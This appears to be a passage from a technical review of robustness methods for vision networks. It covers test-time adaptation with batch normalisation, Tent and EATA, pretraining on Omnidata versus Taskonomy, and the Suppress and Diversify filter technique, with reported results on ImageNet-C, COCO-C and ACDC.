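Test-time adaptation adjusts the model to incoming unlabeled images, rather than changing the images to suit the model as image restoration does.

The simplest version uses batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each internal feature x:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance, γ and β are learned weights, and ε is a tiny constant. An ordinary network uses the mean and variance stored during training. Suppose these are 2 and 1, but fog halves the feature's values, giving them a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After normalisation with the stored values, the mean is −1 instead of 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1. Recalculating the mean and variance from a batch of foggy images restores the range that the next layer received during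 training.

A method called Tent also changes γ and β to make the predictions more confident. It minimizes their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

which is 0.67 for a prediction of 60% dog and 40% cat, and 0.33 for 90% and 10%. This requires a backward pass through the network, which costs roughly as much as two ordinary passes.

Yang and colleagues compared eight adaptation methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with batches of 64 images and one corruption after another. Accuracy was 31.5% with recalculated statistics, 37.3% with Tent, and 42.1% with EATA, which ignores unreliable images and limits how far the weights can drift. A standard ResNet-50 without adaptation averages 39.2% over all five severities, so if the adapted network was also a ResNet-50, EATA did better on the strongest corruptions than the standard network does on average.

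Small batches make the statistics unreliable. With 64 independent images, the estimated mean of a feature is typically off by an eighth of the feature's standard deviation (1/√64), and with 4 images by half. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so 64 of them may give an estimate little better than a single frame would.

Batches that mix conditions are also a problem. For example, half of the frames in a batch might come from a tunnel, where a feature has a mean of 0, and half from a sunny road, where its mean is 2. If the standard deviation is 0.5 in each group, the pooled mean is 1 and the pooled standard deviation is about 1.12. Normalising with these pooled values gives the two groups means of about −0.9 and +0.9, so neither is centred on zero.

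Entropy minimization can also fail because low entropy doesn't mean high accuracy. A classifier that labels every image "dog" with full confidence has an entropy of 0. If a model favors the wrong class in fog, training it to be more confident may reinforce the mistake, and the altered weights stay in use after the fog clears.

In segmentation and depth estimation, one image provides thousands of values for each feature, but they all come from the same scene. In an image of an empty motorway, most of them would describe asphalt and sky, so recalculating the statistics could remove useful information about the scene along with the effect of the weather. Adapting to unlabelled images can reduce accuracy even when the network trains on them before the test. Six of the eight methods that Sakaridis and colleagues used to adapt a segmentation network from Cityscapes to ACDC in this way lowered its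 mIoU.

### Does pretraining on more data help?

Comparisons that keep the architecture fixed suggest that pretraining can help a lot, but that the amount of data alone doesn't predict the gain. When Kar and colleagues trained DPT on the varied images of Omnidata instead of Taskonomy's indoor scans, its error fell by 37% on the After Effects images, from 12.39 to 7.84. On the real photographs in OASIS, its angular error fell by 24%, from 32.13 to 24.42. These gains are far larger than those on synthetic corruptions of Taskonomy, probably because Taskonomy's training images resemble its test images but not web photographs. Differences in training settings may again explain part of the gain.

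Segmentation with another architecture, Detectron, showed a similar pattern. The version trained on Omnidata generally handled hidden objects better than the one trained on Taskonomy, though both got worse as more of an object was hidden. The effect also depended on the object. The Omnidata version's score for a fridge stayed stable until half of it was hidden, while its score for a couch fell steadily.

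In earlier comparisons, pretraining on more classes lowered DepthFormer's mCE on corrupted indoor images by 43 points, a bigger change than any augmentation in this section achieved. But pretraining on more images barely helped a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, perhaps because a model learns little about paintings and embroidery from photographs of objects.

Pretraining does not increase the compute needed to run a given model, and developers can often download the pretrained weights. But it makes it harder to know which corruptions were in the model's training data.

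### Suppress and Diversify

Yang and colleagues developed Suppress and Diversify, which modifies a network's first layer early in training. The method compares each filter's output on clean images with its output on copies with altered contrast and added noise. After five checks, it keeps the half of the filters whose outputs change least. It replaces the rest with altered copies of the stable ones, for example by flipping their weights. The new set then stays fixed for the rest of training. Each check takes a third of a second, compared with 38 minutes for an epoch, and the method adds no computation at test time.

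For a ResNet-50, mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7% to 72.4%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 75.7% to 74.5%. Across the 28 combinations of network and training method tested on the full ImageNet, clean accuracy fell in 22, by 0.5 to 2.4 points.

The method lowered mCE on ImageNet-C in all 28 cases. On ImageNet-C-bar, it lowered mCE in only 16 and raised it in 10. Some of this difference may arise because the method selects filters using contrast and noise, which are both among the corruptions in ImageNet-C. When Yang and colleagues selected a ResNet-18's filters by inverting bright pixels instead, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by 0.9 points, compared with 2.0 when they used contrast and noise.

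It is also unclear how much the selection of stable filters matters. Suppress and Diversify raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7%. In the same group's related study of training dynamics, just freezing the first layers early raised it from 39.2% to 42.5%. But a ResNet-18 kept most of its gain when the selected filters continued to train, so freezing can't fully explain the gain either.

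Dense prediction and object detection also improved on synthetic corruptions. Object detectors draw a box around each object and name it. Their score, mean average precision, measures how accurate the names and boxes are. The table shows that score for COCO and mIoU for the other datasets, before and after adding the method. The last column shows scores on the corrupted version of each dataset, such as COCO-C.

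| Model | Dataset | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 37.6 → 37.2 | 17.5 → 18.2 |
| YOLOv8s | COCO | 46.1 → 45.0 | 25.5 → 27.0 |
| DeepLabv3+ | PASCAL VOC | 75.9 → 75.4 | 44.9 → 48.0 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | 78.6 → 77.9 | 36.2 → 39.2 |
| Mask2Former | Cityscapes | 79.3 → 77.3 | 40.8 → 47.1 |
| Mask2Former | ADE20K | 47.2 → 46.4 | 25.2 → 29.2 |

The gains mostly disappeared on real images taken in bad weather or at night. On ACDC, mIoU changed by no more than 0.3 points for four of the six networks tested, and rose by 1.6 for PSPNet and 3.8 for GCNet. Mask2Former, which gained 6.3 points on corrupted Cityscapes images, lost 0.2 on ACDC, and its mIoU on night images fell from 25.5% to 23.7%.
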